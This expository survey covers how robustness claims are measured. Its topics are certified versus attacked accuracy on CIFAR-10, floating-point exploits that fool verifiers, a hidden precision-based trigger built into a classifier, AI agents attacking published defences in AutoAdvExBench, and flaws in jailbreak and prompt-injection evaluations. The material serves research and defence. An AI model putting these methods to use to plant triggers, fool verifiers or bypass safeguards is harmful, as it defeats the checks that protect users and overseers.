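In the comparison by Melis and colleagues, the highest certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 under ℓ∞ is 40.39%, from a specialised network called SortNet. The leading adversarially trained network scores roughly 74% under AutoAttack at the same budget. The gap of about 33 points could mean that the proofs are too loose, that the attacks miss adversarial examples, or that the provable models are less robust.

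Results from attacking and certifying the same models help to separate these explanations. The first two rows below come from Melis and colleagues, who trained a "student" network to make its robustness easier to prove, with help from an adversarially trained "teacher" of the same design. The others come from *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* (2025). All are for CIFAR-10 at 8/255.

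| Model | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarially trained teacher | 73.55% | 41.99% | about 0% |
| Student trained for provability | 53.69% | 36.69% | 35.84% |
| IBP | 48.9% | 35.4% | 35.3% |
| SABR (IBP on smaller regions) | 52.0% | 35.7% | 35.3% |

The student's true robust accuracy on these images lies between 35.84% and 36.69%, so better proofs or attacks could move either figure by less than a point. The teacher's robust accuracy is much less certain and could be anywhere up to 41.99%. The "about 0%" is a rough figure. The verifier failed on the first ten images, with 1,000 seconds for each, but ten failures in a row are compatible with a success rate of up to 26%.

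Most of the 33-point gap is therefore probably a real difference between models. SortNet classifies only 54.84% of unaltered images correctly, so its robust accuracy could not be near 74% under any proof or attack. But provability alone does not explain the whole gap. The teacher and student have the same architecture, and accuracy under attack fell by only 5.3 points from one to the other, although clean accuracy fell by almost 20. The leading network is also far larger. No proof establishes how much of its 74% is real. The evidence for that figure is that many strong attacks on similar networks have found few further errors.

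Under ℓ2, the best results come from networks that limit how fast their outputs can change. If a network is L-Lipschitz, moving the input a distance d moves the vector of logits by at most L·d. When the top logit leads the next by m, the answer is safe within a distance of

$$\frac{m}{\sqrt{2}\,L}$$

For L = 1 and a lead of 0.3, this radius is 0.21. Computing it takes one pass through the network. In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) keep L at 1 by building the network from operations that preserve distances. With extra training images from a generative model, they certified 81.7% of CIFAR-10 images at 36/255 (0.14) and 55.8% at 108/255 (0.42). On ImageNet their best figures were 41.2% at 36/255 and 22.4% at a radius of 1. These figures are not directly comparable with RobustBench's ℓ2 results for CIFAR-10, which use a budget of 0.5.

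A certificate for one norm also guarantees little about robustness under another. BRONet, an earlier network of this type, had 70.6% certified accuracy at an ℓ2 radius of 36/255, but only 21.0% accuracy under an ℓ∞ attack at 8/255. An attacker who changes all 3,072 values in an image by 8/255 moves it about twelve times the certified ℓ2 radius.

### Rounding errors

Most proofs assume exact arithmetic, but computers round. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ comes to 0, because the 1 is lost when the computer rounds the first sum. In 64-bit arithmetic the result is 1. Results can also depend on the order of the additions, which varies between processors and software libraries.

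Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, used rounding errors to fool networks on images for which MIPVerify, a complete verifier, had declared them robust. They darkened a test image until the verifier only just declared the network robust on it. They then had the verifier find the permitted change that came closest to fooling the network, and added random changes of about 0.0000002 to the altered image, looking for a version that rounding errors would make the network misclassify. They tried 32 images from each of two datasets on five ways of running the same network, and found adversarial examples in 82 of the 320 cases. All five ways failed at least once.

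Those images were artificial, since Jia and Rinard had tuned their brightness to the edge of what the verifier would accept. In *Getting a-Round Guarantees*, Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2022) attacked unaltered MNIST test images instead. They moved each image towards another class in tiny steps until the prediction changed, then used a verifier to check whether the network was robust at exactly that distance. Any certificate of robustness at that distance was therefore false. A verifier based on mixed-integer programming falsely certified 1,531 of 9,671 images for an ordinarily trained network, and β-CROWN falsely certified 53 of 2,078 for a very small one. Attacks on randomised smoothing succeeded up to 21.11% of the time, although α, the permitted probability of a false certificate, was 0.1%.

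These rates do not mean that 16% of certified accuracy is false, because Jin and colleagues chose the radius for each image to lie right at the boundary, where the smallest error matters. They also used ordinary rounded arithmetic to measure the length of each change. When they required the exact length to fall within the radius, the attack success rate against random linear classifiers dropped from about 50% to about 5%. At a fixed budget such as 8/255, few images lie that close to the boundary, so certified accuracy would hardly change. The errors still undermine the guarantee, because an attacker can look for the inputs where it fails.

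### Faulty verifiers and altered networks

Someone who supplies the network can do far more harm. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, built sums like the one above into an MNIST classifier as a hidden trigger. One version had 98.11% accuracy in 64-bit arithmetic and 0.11% in 32-bit arithmetic. All ten verifier set-ups they tested missed a trigger that depended on a precision the verifier did not use, as well as the hardest of three triggers that depended on the order of addition. The proofs were correct for the network as a mathematical function, but the program people would run behaved differently.

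Other errors lie in the verifier. In the same tests, three of the set-ups wrongly certified an older network designed to cause numerical errors in optimisation software. SoundnessBench's planted errors exposed bugs in leading verifiers, but a verifier that passes may still have bugs that they do not trigger.

### Repairs

Jia and Rinard warn that proving robustness for a slightly larger budget than the one claimed, to allow for the error, guarantees nothing, because the size of the error depends on the network and an attacker may be able to enlarge it. Jin and colleagues constructed a linear classifier for which the computed radius was wrong by as much as 1,000.

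They propose rounded interval arithmetic, which replaces every number with a lower bound, rounded down, and an upper bound, rounded up. The tester then reports the lower bound of the radius. This reduced the success rate of their attack on random linear classifiers to zero. Jia and Rinard also suggest quantised networks, whose values are multiples of a fixed step, so that rounding to the nearest multiple removes the error completely. Solvers with exact arithmetic would work too, but they are slow, and the deployed network would also have to run in exact arithmetic.

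*Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026) accounts for rounding error in Lipschitz certificates, which somewhat reduces certified accuracy. The method requires that each layer's number of inputs times the relative rounding error be less than 1. In 16-bit arithmetic that error is 1/2,048, so a layer that takes all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image as input fails the condition, and the program does not certify the model.

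Even with these repairs, a verifier must account for how the network will run. Szász and colleagues think a sound verifier will need strong assumptions about the deployed system, preferably a fixed order of operations that the verifier follows exactly. A certificate should therefore specify the precision, software and hardware it covers.

### CLEVER, an estimate that looks like a bound

Readers can also mistake an estimate for a guarantee. *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) introduced CLEVER, a score that estimates the smallest change that can fool a model. Like a Lipschitz certificate, it divides the true class's lead by the fastest rate at which that lead can shrink. Nobody knows this rate for an ordinary network, so CLEVER samples random points near the image, records the steepest slope in each batch, and uses extreme value statistics to estimate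 the steepest slope overall.

Goodfellow (2018), in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, objected that an estimate of a lower bound is not a lower bound. For example, the invented rounding defence from earlier has zero slope at almost every point that CLEVER could sample, so the score would suggest that no change to the input can alter the answer, although a small one does.

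The developers replied in *On Extensions of CLEVER* (2018) that testers could combine the score with BPDA, which gives such steps a usable slope. This answers the objection when the tester has noticed the masking and can approximate it well. But an attack's success depends on the same two conditions, so CLEVER can overstate robustness just as an attack can, and it cannot serve as a lower limit.

### The inputs a proof covers

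Even a flawless certificate applies to only one input. Carlini and colleagues note that these proofs generally show only that no adversarial example exists within a given distance of each image in a specific set. They contrast this with provably correct cryptography, where the proof covers the property that users care about. A certified accuracy of 40% on CIFAR-10 means that about 4,000 particular photographs have a guarantee. It is only an estimate of the share of new photographs that could be certified, subject to sampling error and the assumption that they resemble the test set. A system with a fast certificate can check each new input as it arrives, but nobody can know in advance which inputs will pass, and an unchecked input has no guarantee.

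## Whether published defences can be rerun, by people or by AI agents

Attacking or certifying a published defence again requires a working copy. Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) collected as many working copies as they could for *AutoAdvExBench*, which tests whether AI agents can break them. An agent here is a language model that can write and run code, read the results and choose its next step. While collecting the defences, the researchers found that most of the released code would not run.

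### From 612,495 papers to 46

| What remained | How they selected it | Papers |
|---|---|---|
| Nearly everything posted to arXiv, a preprint server, in ten years | Automatic download | 612,495 |
| Papers on related subjects | A simple text classifier | just over 10,000 |
| Possible defences | GPT-4o, prompted with a few examples | 1,652 |
| Distinct defences with public code | A search for links to code, then reading by hand | 211 |
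| Defences that ran | A few hours of work on each | 46 |

The two automatic filters only found candidate papers. Carlini and colleagues let GPT-4o accept many irrelevant papers so that it would miss few defences, which means that not all of the 1,652 papers describe defences.

The number dropped to 211 because some papers did not propose a defence, some had no public code, and some were too similar to others. Carlini and colleagues do not give a separate count for each reason. Adversarial training has dozens of variants that differ in how the network learns but make no difference to an attacker, so they kept only one or a few. The ratio of 211 to 1,652 is therefore not the share of defence papers that release code.

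The last step best shows whether outsiders can rerun this research. Of the 211 defences, 46 (22%) ran. (The published list repeats two titles, so these are 44 different papers.) Most failures came from outdated software libraries or from missing instructions for installing the software or training a model. Carlini and colleagues add that they are not calling the other papers wrong, and that in many cases they could not assemble a compatible set of Python libraries.

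The 22% measures how often a skilled outsider could get a defence running within a few hours. With more time, some of the rest would probably have run too. But several developers helped to get their own defences working, so the figure might have been lower without them. Code that fails now may have run when its developers released it, and code that runs may still fail the harder test of reproducing the published accuracy. Still, anyone who wants to check one of the 165 defences that didn't run must first repair or rebuild it.

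*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* reports that the team that broke most of the ICLR 2018 defences spent five times longer re-implementing them than testing them. Releasing the code and models could have avoided most of that re-implementation.

The problem also occurs outside this field. In *Position*, Wolter and Veeramacheneni (2025) checked the code repositories of papers from three leading machine-learning conferences for common engineering practices. They argue that better software engineering would make earlier results easier to verify.

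### What surveys of papers have counted

A paper can release working code and still contain a poor evaluation. Tramèr and colleagues estimated that nearly all defence papers included an adaptive attack by 2020, but they broke all thirteen of the defences they examined, so counting the papers that include such an attack does not measure how good the attacks were.

*Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (Arp, Quiring and colleagues, 2020) judged the quality of evaluations by checking 30 papers for ten common mistakes. The papers came from the previous ten years of four top security conferences. Two reviewers read each paper independently, then discussed it in front of a third who could settle disputes. The reviewers could consult released code and data, and they gave each paper the benefit of the doubt. Before these discussions, their agreement was 0.83 on a scale where 1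 is perfect and values above 0.8 count as reliable.

Every paper that Arp and colleagues reviewed had at least three of the mistakes they looked for. More than half had an at least partly inappropriate threat model, meaning that the researchers had not properly considered attacks on the machine learning itself. Some papers did not describe how the researchers had chosen their settings, so the reviewers could not rule out that the test data had influenced the choice.

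These results show that leading conferences accepted security papers with little or no analysis of attackers, but they do not give an error rate for defences against adversarial examples. The 30 papers used machine learning for tasks such as detecting malware or network intrusions, and most of their developers never claimed robust accuracy. Arp and colleagues also picked the papers as representative examples instead of drawing them at random. Even in a random sample of 30, a share of one half would have a margin of error of about 18 percentage points.

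Arp and colleagues also asked 135 authors for their views and received 49 replies, covering 13 of the 30 papers. All who replied accepted that at least one of the mistakes might affect their own paper, and on average they agreed with 63% of the specific findings. Those who replied may have been more sympathetic to the findings than those who did not.

Some security conferences now check released code. *Measuring Ease of Reuse for Security Research Artifacts with Results-Reproduced Badges* explains that their highest badge means independent evaluators used the code to reproduce a paper's key claims. This helps catch reporting mistakes, but it would not catch a weak attack. Rerunning the original tests of the error-correcting-code defence would presumably have given about 57% again, because the rounding problem that stopped the attack was in the code.

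### How well agents broke defences in 2025

The AutoAdvExBench benchmark combines the 46 papers' defences with simpler ones. The papers yielded 51 implementations, because some propose several defences and other researchers had re-implemented some of the defences. Carlini and colleagues added 24 teaching versions from a self-study course, whose developers had rewritten published defences to be as short and clear as possible.

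For each defence, the agent can use the source code, a correct program for running the defence, and 1,000 images. It must return altered versions of those images within an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet and 0.3 for MNIST. The defence then classifies the altered images, so the attack can be judged without anyone reading it. A defence counts as broken if its accuracy on the altered images is below half its clean accuracy.

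The July 2025 conference version of *AutoAdvExBench* by Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) contains the highest scores. The first two rows below come from the original version, released that March.

| Agent's language model | Teaching versions broken | Real implementations broken |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 75% | 13% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 54% | 21% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 79% | 30% |
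| Several agents combined | 87% | 37% |

The original version gives two counts for Claude 3.5 Sonnet on the real implementations, 6 and 9 out of 51, so its score may be 12% or 18%. Either way, results on the teaching versions were a poor guide to results on the real implementations. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Opus 4 scored almost the same on the teaching versions, but Opus 4 broke about twice as many real implementations.

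Even a perfect attacker would probably not reach 100%, because one of the defences, Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network, has 87.3% clean accuracy and 44.0% under AutoAttack. That is just above half its clean accuracy (43.7%), so the network would count as unbroken. The rule also does not count smaller errors, such as a claimed robust accuracy of 70% that is really 50%.

The agents worked through four steps, which show where they got stuck. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had these results on the 51 real implementations:

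1. It wrote a program that takes an image and returns the defence's class probabilities for 31 of them.
2. It made that program usable for computing gradients for 22.
3. It ran a working FGSM attack, with a single step, on 13.
4. It ran a successful PGD attack, with many steps, on 11.

Most of the agent's failures came before the attack began. Many defences alter the image with ordinary Python code that standard software cannot differentiate, and the agent often failed to rewrite that code in differentiable form. For some randomised defences, the agent had a correct program but rejected it because the outputs differed slightly from run to run. In one case it replaced a troublesome step with an invented gradient, the sum of the pixels, which gave the attack no useful direction. The agent never found the right repair for defences that masked their gradients.

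The agents failed on old software, as people had. None of them broke any of the 16 defences written for version 1 of TensorFlow, a machine-learning library, because they kept calling functions that this version does not have. Claude 3.7 Sonnet broke 11 of the other 35 defences, or 31%.

Comparing the agents' results with those of the human attacks in earlier sections shows how much the agents missed. The benchmark's copies of the defences may differ from those the human attackers tested, so only large gaps between the two sets of results are meaningful.

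| Defence | Clean accuracy of the benchmark's copy | Lowest accuracy under any agent in March 2025 | Accuracy under the human attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| k-winners-take-all | 85.0% | 2.0% | at most 0.16% |
| Error-correcting output codes | 89.0% | 62.9% | under 5% |
| SODEF | 94.4% | 90.9% | 52.2% |
| Ensemble everything everywhere | 85.2% | 83.7% | 10.9% |

An agent almost matched the experts on k-winners-take-all, but on SODEF the best agent did far worse than the defence's developers, who had reported 57.8%.

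These scores are out of date. In *Claudini* (2026), agents with access to more than 30 published attacks on language models devised new attack algorithms that outperformed all of them. But a high score on the same 75 defences would be hard to interpret today. Researchers had already published attacks on several of them, and logs of the agents' own attempts are on a public website, *Traces for Automatic Exploitation of Adversarial Example Defenses*. A newer model may have learned from both. This hardly mattered in early 2025, since agents did not do significantly better even when Carlini and colleagues gave them the paper describing the attack. Defences published after a model's training would be a fairer test.

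The benchmark also leaves out the 165 defences that people could not get running, so it does not measure how well agents can get old code working again, even though they could save the most time there.

### Auto-ART

Another way to make testing cheaper is to screen models before attacking them. Talluri (2026), in *AUTO-ART*, presents a free tool with over 50 attacks that first computes two quick scores. One of them, the Robustness Diagnostic Index (RDI), uses the values in a network's second-to-last layer:

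$$\text{RDI} = \frac{d_{\text{between}} - d_{\text{within}}}{d_{\text{between}}}$$

Here d_between is the average distance between the centres of different classes, and d_within is the average distance from an image to the centre of its own class. If these are 10 and 2, the score is 0.8, and the tool reports "high robustness" for anything above 0.7.

Talluri computed the index for ten CIFAR-10 models from RobustBench and compared its ranking with AutoAttack's. Talluri reports a Kendall's τ of 0.82, which is the share of pairs of models that both rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. However, 42 of the 45 pairs are in the same order when ranked by the published scores, which gives a τ of 0.87.

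That agreement is weaker evidence for the index than it appears. The index is calculated without attacked images, so a network that separates unaltered images well can score highly even if tiny changes to those images move them from one class to another. Testing ordinary networks, which separate classes well but have almost no robustness, would check for this problem, but all ten models came from a leaderboard of robust ones. Talluri also used the same ten models to choose the thresholds for "high" and "low" robustness.

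The second score is meant to detect gradient masking. It is the average length of the loss gradient, and a value above 0.1 counts as a warning. But many masked defences have gradients that are too small. The invented rounding defence from earlier has a gradient of zero, so it would pass this check. The tool also checks for a gap between white-box and black-box results and for gradients that change when someone adds noise, and it reports masking when two of the three warning signs appear. Rounding would trigger only the warning about the gap, since its gradient stays at zero under small amounts of noise, so the tool would not report masking.

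Talluri reports a detection rate of 92%, or about 11 of 12 set-ups with known masking. He chose the 0.1 threshold to reach at least 92% on those same 12, so the figure does not predict how well the tool would do on new defences. Even without that problem, 11 successes in 12 would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 62% to nearly 100%.

Other figures in the paper conflict. The abstract gives a 23.5-point gap between average and worst-case robustness across several norms. In the experiments that gap is 11.2 points, and 23.5 points is the drop from the ordinary ℓ∞ result to the worst case. Talluri claims that screening is 30 times faster than AutoAttack, based on an AutoAttack run of about 360 seconds, but elsewhere gives 5,420 seconds for the largest type of network. Although the title mentions "LLM-driven breaking", none of the six experiments uses a language model to break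 a defence. Auto-ART may be a convenient collection of attacks, but its screening scores don't justify skipping a full attack.

### What cheap re-testing would change

In early 2025, running an agent cost between $0.51 and $3.74 per defence, depending on the model, so a conference that receives 100 defence papers could try an agent on all of them for less than $400. That would help with the shortage of reviewers who can judge such tests, and a successful attack is easy to confirm. Developers could also run an agent before they submit, when a failure would harm them less than a public one.

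Reviewers could learn more from a failed attack if the agent broke a larger share of weak defences. At a hypothetical conference, 80 of 100 defences are weak, meaning their figures are badly overstated. An agent that breaks 24 of the weak ones (30%) leaves 56 among the 76 survivors, so the weak share falls only from 80% to 74%. An agent that breaks 90% of them leaves 8 among 28 survivors, or 29%. With 2025 agents, reviewers should have acted on successful attacks and largely ignored failed ones.

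Developers could also adjust a defence until a particular agent fails to break it, as they can with AutoAttack. Reviewers could reduce this risk by running a different agent after submission, with instructions the developers have not seen.

Selective reporting is another risk. *APEX* (2026) presents a defence against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads. The paper tried *AutoDojo* (2026), an automatic test that rewrites the hidden instructions to suit each defence, but left the results out of its reported tests because attack success rose only slightly above that of the original attacks. It discloses this and limits the observation to the attack and model it tried. A worst-case figure should still include an attack that is even slightly stronger.

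Automatic tests can also raise false alarms, since an agent may break a copy that differs from the published defence. Carlini and colleagues warn that a successful attack in their benchmark does not conclusively break the original, because they may have used a simplified version or poor settings. The benchmark's copy of DISCO, the image-cleaning defence from an earlier section, classified only 8.9% of unaltered images correctly, so it was clearly not working as intended.

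An agent reduced the benchmark's copy of mixup inference to 1.9% accuracy, while Tramèr and colleagues' attack had left 43.9%. This doesn't show that the agent was the better attacker, because the two copies probably used networks that were trained differently. The network in Tramèr and colleagues' test kept 42.5% accuracy under attack even without the defence, so it was probably adversarially trained. The benchmark's copy had 93.4% clean accuracy, which is more typical of ordinary training.

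If faulty copies made 5 of the 20 sound defences at the invented conference look broken, the weaker agent would report 29 breaks, of which 5 (17%) would be false. Reviewers could catch most such errors by checking that the copy matches the published clean accuracy and that the original attack gives roughly the published robust accuracy. They could then run the agent's adversarial images on the developers' own trained model. If those images fool it within the stated budget, differences between the copy and the original no longer matter.

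## Measuring the robustness of language-model defences

Developers train language models to refuse some requests, such as requests for help building a weapon. A jailbreak is an input that gets the model to comply anyway. Defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection include extra training, added instructions, and filters on the model's inputs or outputs. Researchers usually report the attack success rate, so a low figure is good for the defence.

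Published robustness figures for language-model defences have proved as unreliable as those for image classifiers. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues used stronger adaptive attacks to bypass twelve published defences, most of which had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations. Tests of language models also have their own faults, some of which make a defence look weaker than it is.

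### Harder to define, solve and evaluate

Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress* that robustness is harder to define, achieve and measure for language models than for image classifiers.

An attack on an image classifier has to stay within a stated budget and produce a wrong label. Text has no agreed equivalent of that budget. A language model should never give out dangerous instructions, whatever the input, so researchers usually let the attacker write anything. Some also let the attacker retrain the model, which would be pointless for an image classifier because anyone could train it to be wrong. It is also unclear which successful attacks matter, since a model that repeats harmful text supplied by the user gives the user nothing new.

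Searching for attacks is also harder, because text is made of separate tokens that an attacker cannot adjust gradually, as they can a pixel, and no formula measures how harmful a reply is. Rando and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which people found better attacks than automated methods did. The AI agents in *Claudini* have since outperformed published attacks, but that comparison did not include human attackers. Robustness also cannot be proved without a defined set of permitted inputs for the proof to cover.

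A program can check whether an attack on an image classifier worked by comparing two labels, but deciding whether a language model's reply is harmful takes judgement. Researchers usually leave that decision to another language model, called a judge. Many of the most important models are also closed, and their developers update them without notice, so other researchers may be unable to repeat a test.

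Some researchers think jailbreaks are easier to defend against than attacks on image classifiers, because a language model only has to avoid certain outputs, while a classifier has to be right about every image. Rando and colleagues reply that the same harmful knowledge can take many forms, so it is still hard to define or test what it means for a model never to produce it. They accept that newer models are generally harder to attack, but see this as progress against typical attacks and not against the worst case. Their paper's title is stronger than its argument, which shows that progress is hard to measure, not that there has been none.

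### Small prompt sets

Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, found that the usual test sets contain only 100 to 500 harmful prompts and some papers use as few as 40 of them. If an attack succeeds on 75 of 150 prompts, the 95% confidence interval for its success rate runs from 42% to 58%. If it succeeds on none of 40, the result is still compatible with a true rate of almost 9%. A small set can reveal a large effect with few resources, as Beyer and colleagues concede, but it cannot show which of two good defences is better.

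The prompts may also fail to test what they are supposed to. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, examined a set of 160 prompts that its developers had written to violate AI companies' usage policies. Of the ten prompts about political activities, one clearly violated OpenAI's policy, seven were borderline and two were clearly allowed. The test counts an answer to either of the allowed prompts as a successful attack, even though a model should answer them.

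A defence can also look stronger than it is if its developers trained it on the test prompts or similar ones. Beyer and colleagues recommend using separate prompts for training and testing, and releasing new test prompts regularly.

### One reply or the best of 392

Small choices in the set-up can change the result considerably. Beyer and colleagues ran one attack on Llama 3.1 8B with several reasonable configurations, which differed in details such as the template that formats the conversation and the numerical precision of the model's weights. The success rate ranged from 71% to 85%. Leaving out the system message, the standing instructions that precede a conversation, lowered the rate to 47%.

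Robustness figures also depend on how the model picks its words. Most tests use greedy decoding, in which the model always picks the most likely next token and so gives the same reply each time it gets the same prompt. Deployed chatbots usually pick tokens with some randomness, so a model that refuses a request under greedy decoding may comply with it in a fraction of real conversations.

Because a language model's replies are random, an attack is more likely to succeed the more attempts it gets, as with randomised image defences. Chouldechova and colleagues re-examined a paper that reported 89% success for its own method and 31% for an older one. The new method got 392 replies per prompt, while the older one got a single reply. If each reply has a 1% chance of being harmful, there is a 98% chance that at least one of 392 will be. The comparison therefore does not show which method is better.

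They also sent each of the 160 unaltered prompts to Llama 2 7B Chat 50 times, with a setting that makes replies more random. The judge found at least one success for 83% of the prompts. In an earlier comparison of 17 jailbreak methods on the same model, the best method scored 88%, and unaltered prompts with one reply each scored 31%. The two studies used different judges, so their figures are not strictly comparable, and some of the 83% may be judging errors, which accumulate over 50 replies. Even so, a paper that allows an attack many attempts should give the unaltered prompts just as many.

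### How a judge distorts a low success rate

Suppose an attack truly succeeds on a share s of prompts. The judge recognises a share t of harmful replies and wrongly flags a share f of harmless ones. With one reply per prompt, the expected reported rate is

$$\text{reported rate} = t\,s + f\,(1-s)$$

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of a judge that misses 10% of the answers it should accept and wrongly accepts 30% of the others. In a hypothetical test of 1,000 replies, 20 of them harmful, a judge with the same error rates would flag 18 of the harmful replies and 294 of the 980 harmless ones. The reported attack success rate would be 31.2%, although the true rate is 2%.

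Better judges still cause trouble at low rates. Each judge below recognises 90% of harmful replies:

| Harmless replies wrongly flagged | Reported rate if the true rate is 2% | Reported rate if the true rate is 40% |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 31.2% | 54.0% |
| 5% | 6.7% | 39.0% |
| 1% | 2.8% | 36.6% |

With the middle judge, a defence that cuts the attack success rate from 40% to 2%, a factor of 20, appears to cut it by a factor of less than 6. Most of the replies that the judge still counts as successful attacks are harmless.

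Repeated attempts make this worse. If the middle judge's errors are independent and the attacker gets 50 replies per prompt, a model that never produces anything harmful will appear to fail on 92% of prompts.

A weak attack can only make the measured jailbreak success rate too low, but a judge can make it too low by missing harmful replies or too high by flagging harmless ones. These errors may partly cancel out.

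### How often judges are wrong

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) checked automatic judges against 6,642 human labels of replies from four models under five attacks. One automatic judge had already flagged every reply as harmful, but the human labellers agreed with it on only 1,437, or 22%. (The paper swaps the percentages for harmful and harmless replies.) On a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless replies, four other judges were right less than 60% of the time on average, when guessing would give 50%.

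The study deliberately left out easy cases such as plain refusals, which rarely got past the first judge, so accuracy on all replies would be much higher. The 22% is more relevant to published success rates because it measures how often a reported success was real, though it would differ with another judge or mix of attacks. In one comparison, the attack with the highest reported success rate had the lowest rate after correction for false alarms. That attack samples a large number of replies, which gives the judge more chances to make a mistake.

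Other studies found that judges miss harm. Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025), in *Know Thy Judge*, found that changing the style of replies raised the share of harmful ones that a judge missed by up to 24 percentage points. When replies were altered to deceive them, some judges passed every harmful one as safe. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025), in *Safer or Luckier?*, tested 11 judges and found that apologetic wording alone could shift their preferences about which reply was safer by up to 98%. Combining several judges reduced the problem but did not remove it. According to *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026), judges are less reliable on subjective criteria and on nuanced or regulated kinds of harm.

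Judge errors matter most when they differ between the models or defences being compared. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example of two models that both truly fail on 50% of prompts. The judge is 80% accurate on each, but it raises more false alarms on one and misses more harm on the other, so the reported failure rates are 60% and 46%. Beyer and colleagues compared two widely used judges on over five million replies and found they disagreed about success rates by up to 25% for particular attacks and 24% for particular models. A defence changes how a model writes, so it can easily change the judge's error rate.

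An earlier version of *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a defence that checks each reply with the same judge the test uses and blocks any reply the judge flags as harmful. The test would score this defence as perfectly safe even if the judge missed some harmful replies.

### Correcting the reported rate

If the judge's error rates are known, the formula above can be turned round:

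$$s = \frac{\text{reported rate} - f}{t - f}$$

For the middle judge, (0.067 − 0.05)/(0.90 − 0.05) recovers the true 2%. In practice, researchers estimate t and f by having people label some of the replies. If the judge wrongly flags 5 of 100 harmless replies, its actual false-alarm rate could be from about 2% to 11%. At 3%, the corrected success rate would be 4.3%, and at 7% it would be slightly below zero. A claim of near-zero success therefore needs many human labels, or a person to check every reply the judge flags and a sample of the others.

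Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, shows that reusing one measurement of a judge's errors for every model can lead to wrong conclusions. The correction divides by t − f, so when that difference is small, a slight error in either rate has a large effect. Fiedler used judges to mark two models' answers to biology questions. For one judge, t − f was 0.38 on one model's answers and only 0.09 on the other's. Applying shared error rates in this study could produce a confident conclusion that the worse model was better. The judges marked answers as right or wrong, but the same arithmetic applies when they judge harm. Researchers who compare a model with and without a defence should therefore measure the judge's errors separately for each version.

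### Scoring one round or fifteen

A fixed list of attacks cannot respond to the defence. Jain, Hartmann and Li (2026), in *Adaptive Adversaries*, presented a benchmark at ICML 2026 in which a language model plays the attacker. It sees the defending model's reply and can try again, for up to 15 rounds, while the defending model starts afresh each time. The benchmark has 21 scenarios, and fixed rules decide whether an attack succeeded, so there is no judge. Three models played both roles, which gave 315 contests for each defending model:

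| Defending model | Success in round 1 | Success within 15 rounds | Within 15 rounds, broader scoring rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.0% | 7.9% | 15.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.0% | 9.5% | 10.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.0% | 16.8% | 22.2% |

Jain and colleagues' conference abstract gives slightly higher figures for 15 rounds, from 8.3% to 19.0%. Success was still rising when the contests stopped, so more rounds would probably have raised it further.

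Extra attempts alone might explain the increase, since a 1% chance per attempt becomes 14% over 15 attempts. Jain and colleagues tested this on three scenarios with 15 attempts per contest. Attackers won 13 of 36 contests when they could see their earlier attempts and the replies, and none when they could not, so learning from the replies mattered. However, Jain and colleagues had revised the scenarios so that attacks could succeed over several rounds, which may make the gap larger than in ordinary use.

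The last column shows that what counts as success depends on the choice of fixed rule. The broader rule searches the whole output for forbidden text, including text the attacker supplied. Using it reverses the ranking of Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, although chance could explain the gap between them under either rule.

Jain and colleagues also replayed the inputs from 62 successful contests. These inputs succeeded again in 67% of trials on the same model, but in only 12% on the other two. A new model can therefore do well on a list of old attacks simply because the attacks targeted a different model.

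### Legitimate requests that a defence blocks

A language model that refuses everything has an attack success rate of zero, so evaluations also need to measure a defence's false-positive rate, the share of legitimate behaviour that it wrongly flags. Chu (2026) reviewed 116 papers in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* and found that most evaluations report how many attacks a defence stops but not its false-positive rate. Chu gives no count, so the size of this gap is uncertain. Beyer and colleagues similarly complain that developers test many jailbreak defences for general ability but not for unnecessary refusals.

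Chu's example is a defence that stops 95% of attacks but has a false-positive rate of 40%. If one request in 1,000 is an attack, this defence stops 95 attacks in every 100,000 requests and blocks 39,960 legitimate requests. Even with a false-positive rate of 1%, it would block about ten legitimate requests for every attack it stopped.

Testing how a defence handles ordinary requests takes fairly little computation, since each request needs only one reply. Jain and colleagues ran this test in a competition for defences, where the median team's entry handled 96.6% of ordinary requests acceptably at the first attempt. A language model judged the replies. The requests came from different scenarios than the final security tests, so the result does not show how many legitimate requests a defence would block in the scenarios where it stopped attacks.

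### Raising the attacker's cost

A defence that attackers can eventually beat may still be worth using. Suppose it lowers an attacker's chance of success per attempt from 20% to 1%. The attacker then needs 100 attempts on average instead of 5. At ten cents each, the cost rises from 50 cents to $10, which might put off a curious user but not a fraudster who expects to make thousands. Rando and colleagues acknowledge that layered defences have clearly protected users from harmful content, but they worry that the complexity and secrecy of these systems also keep outsiders from testing them properly.

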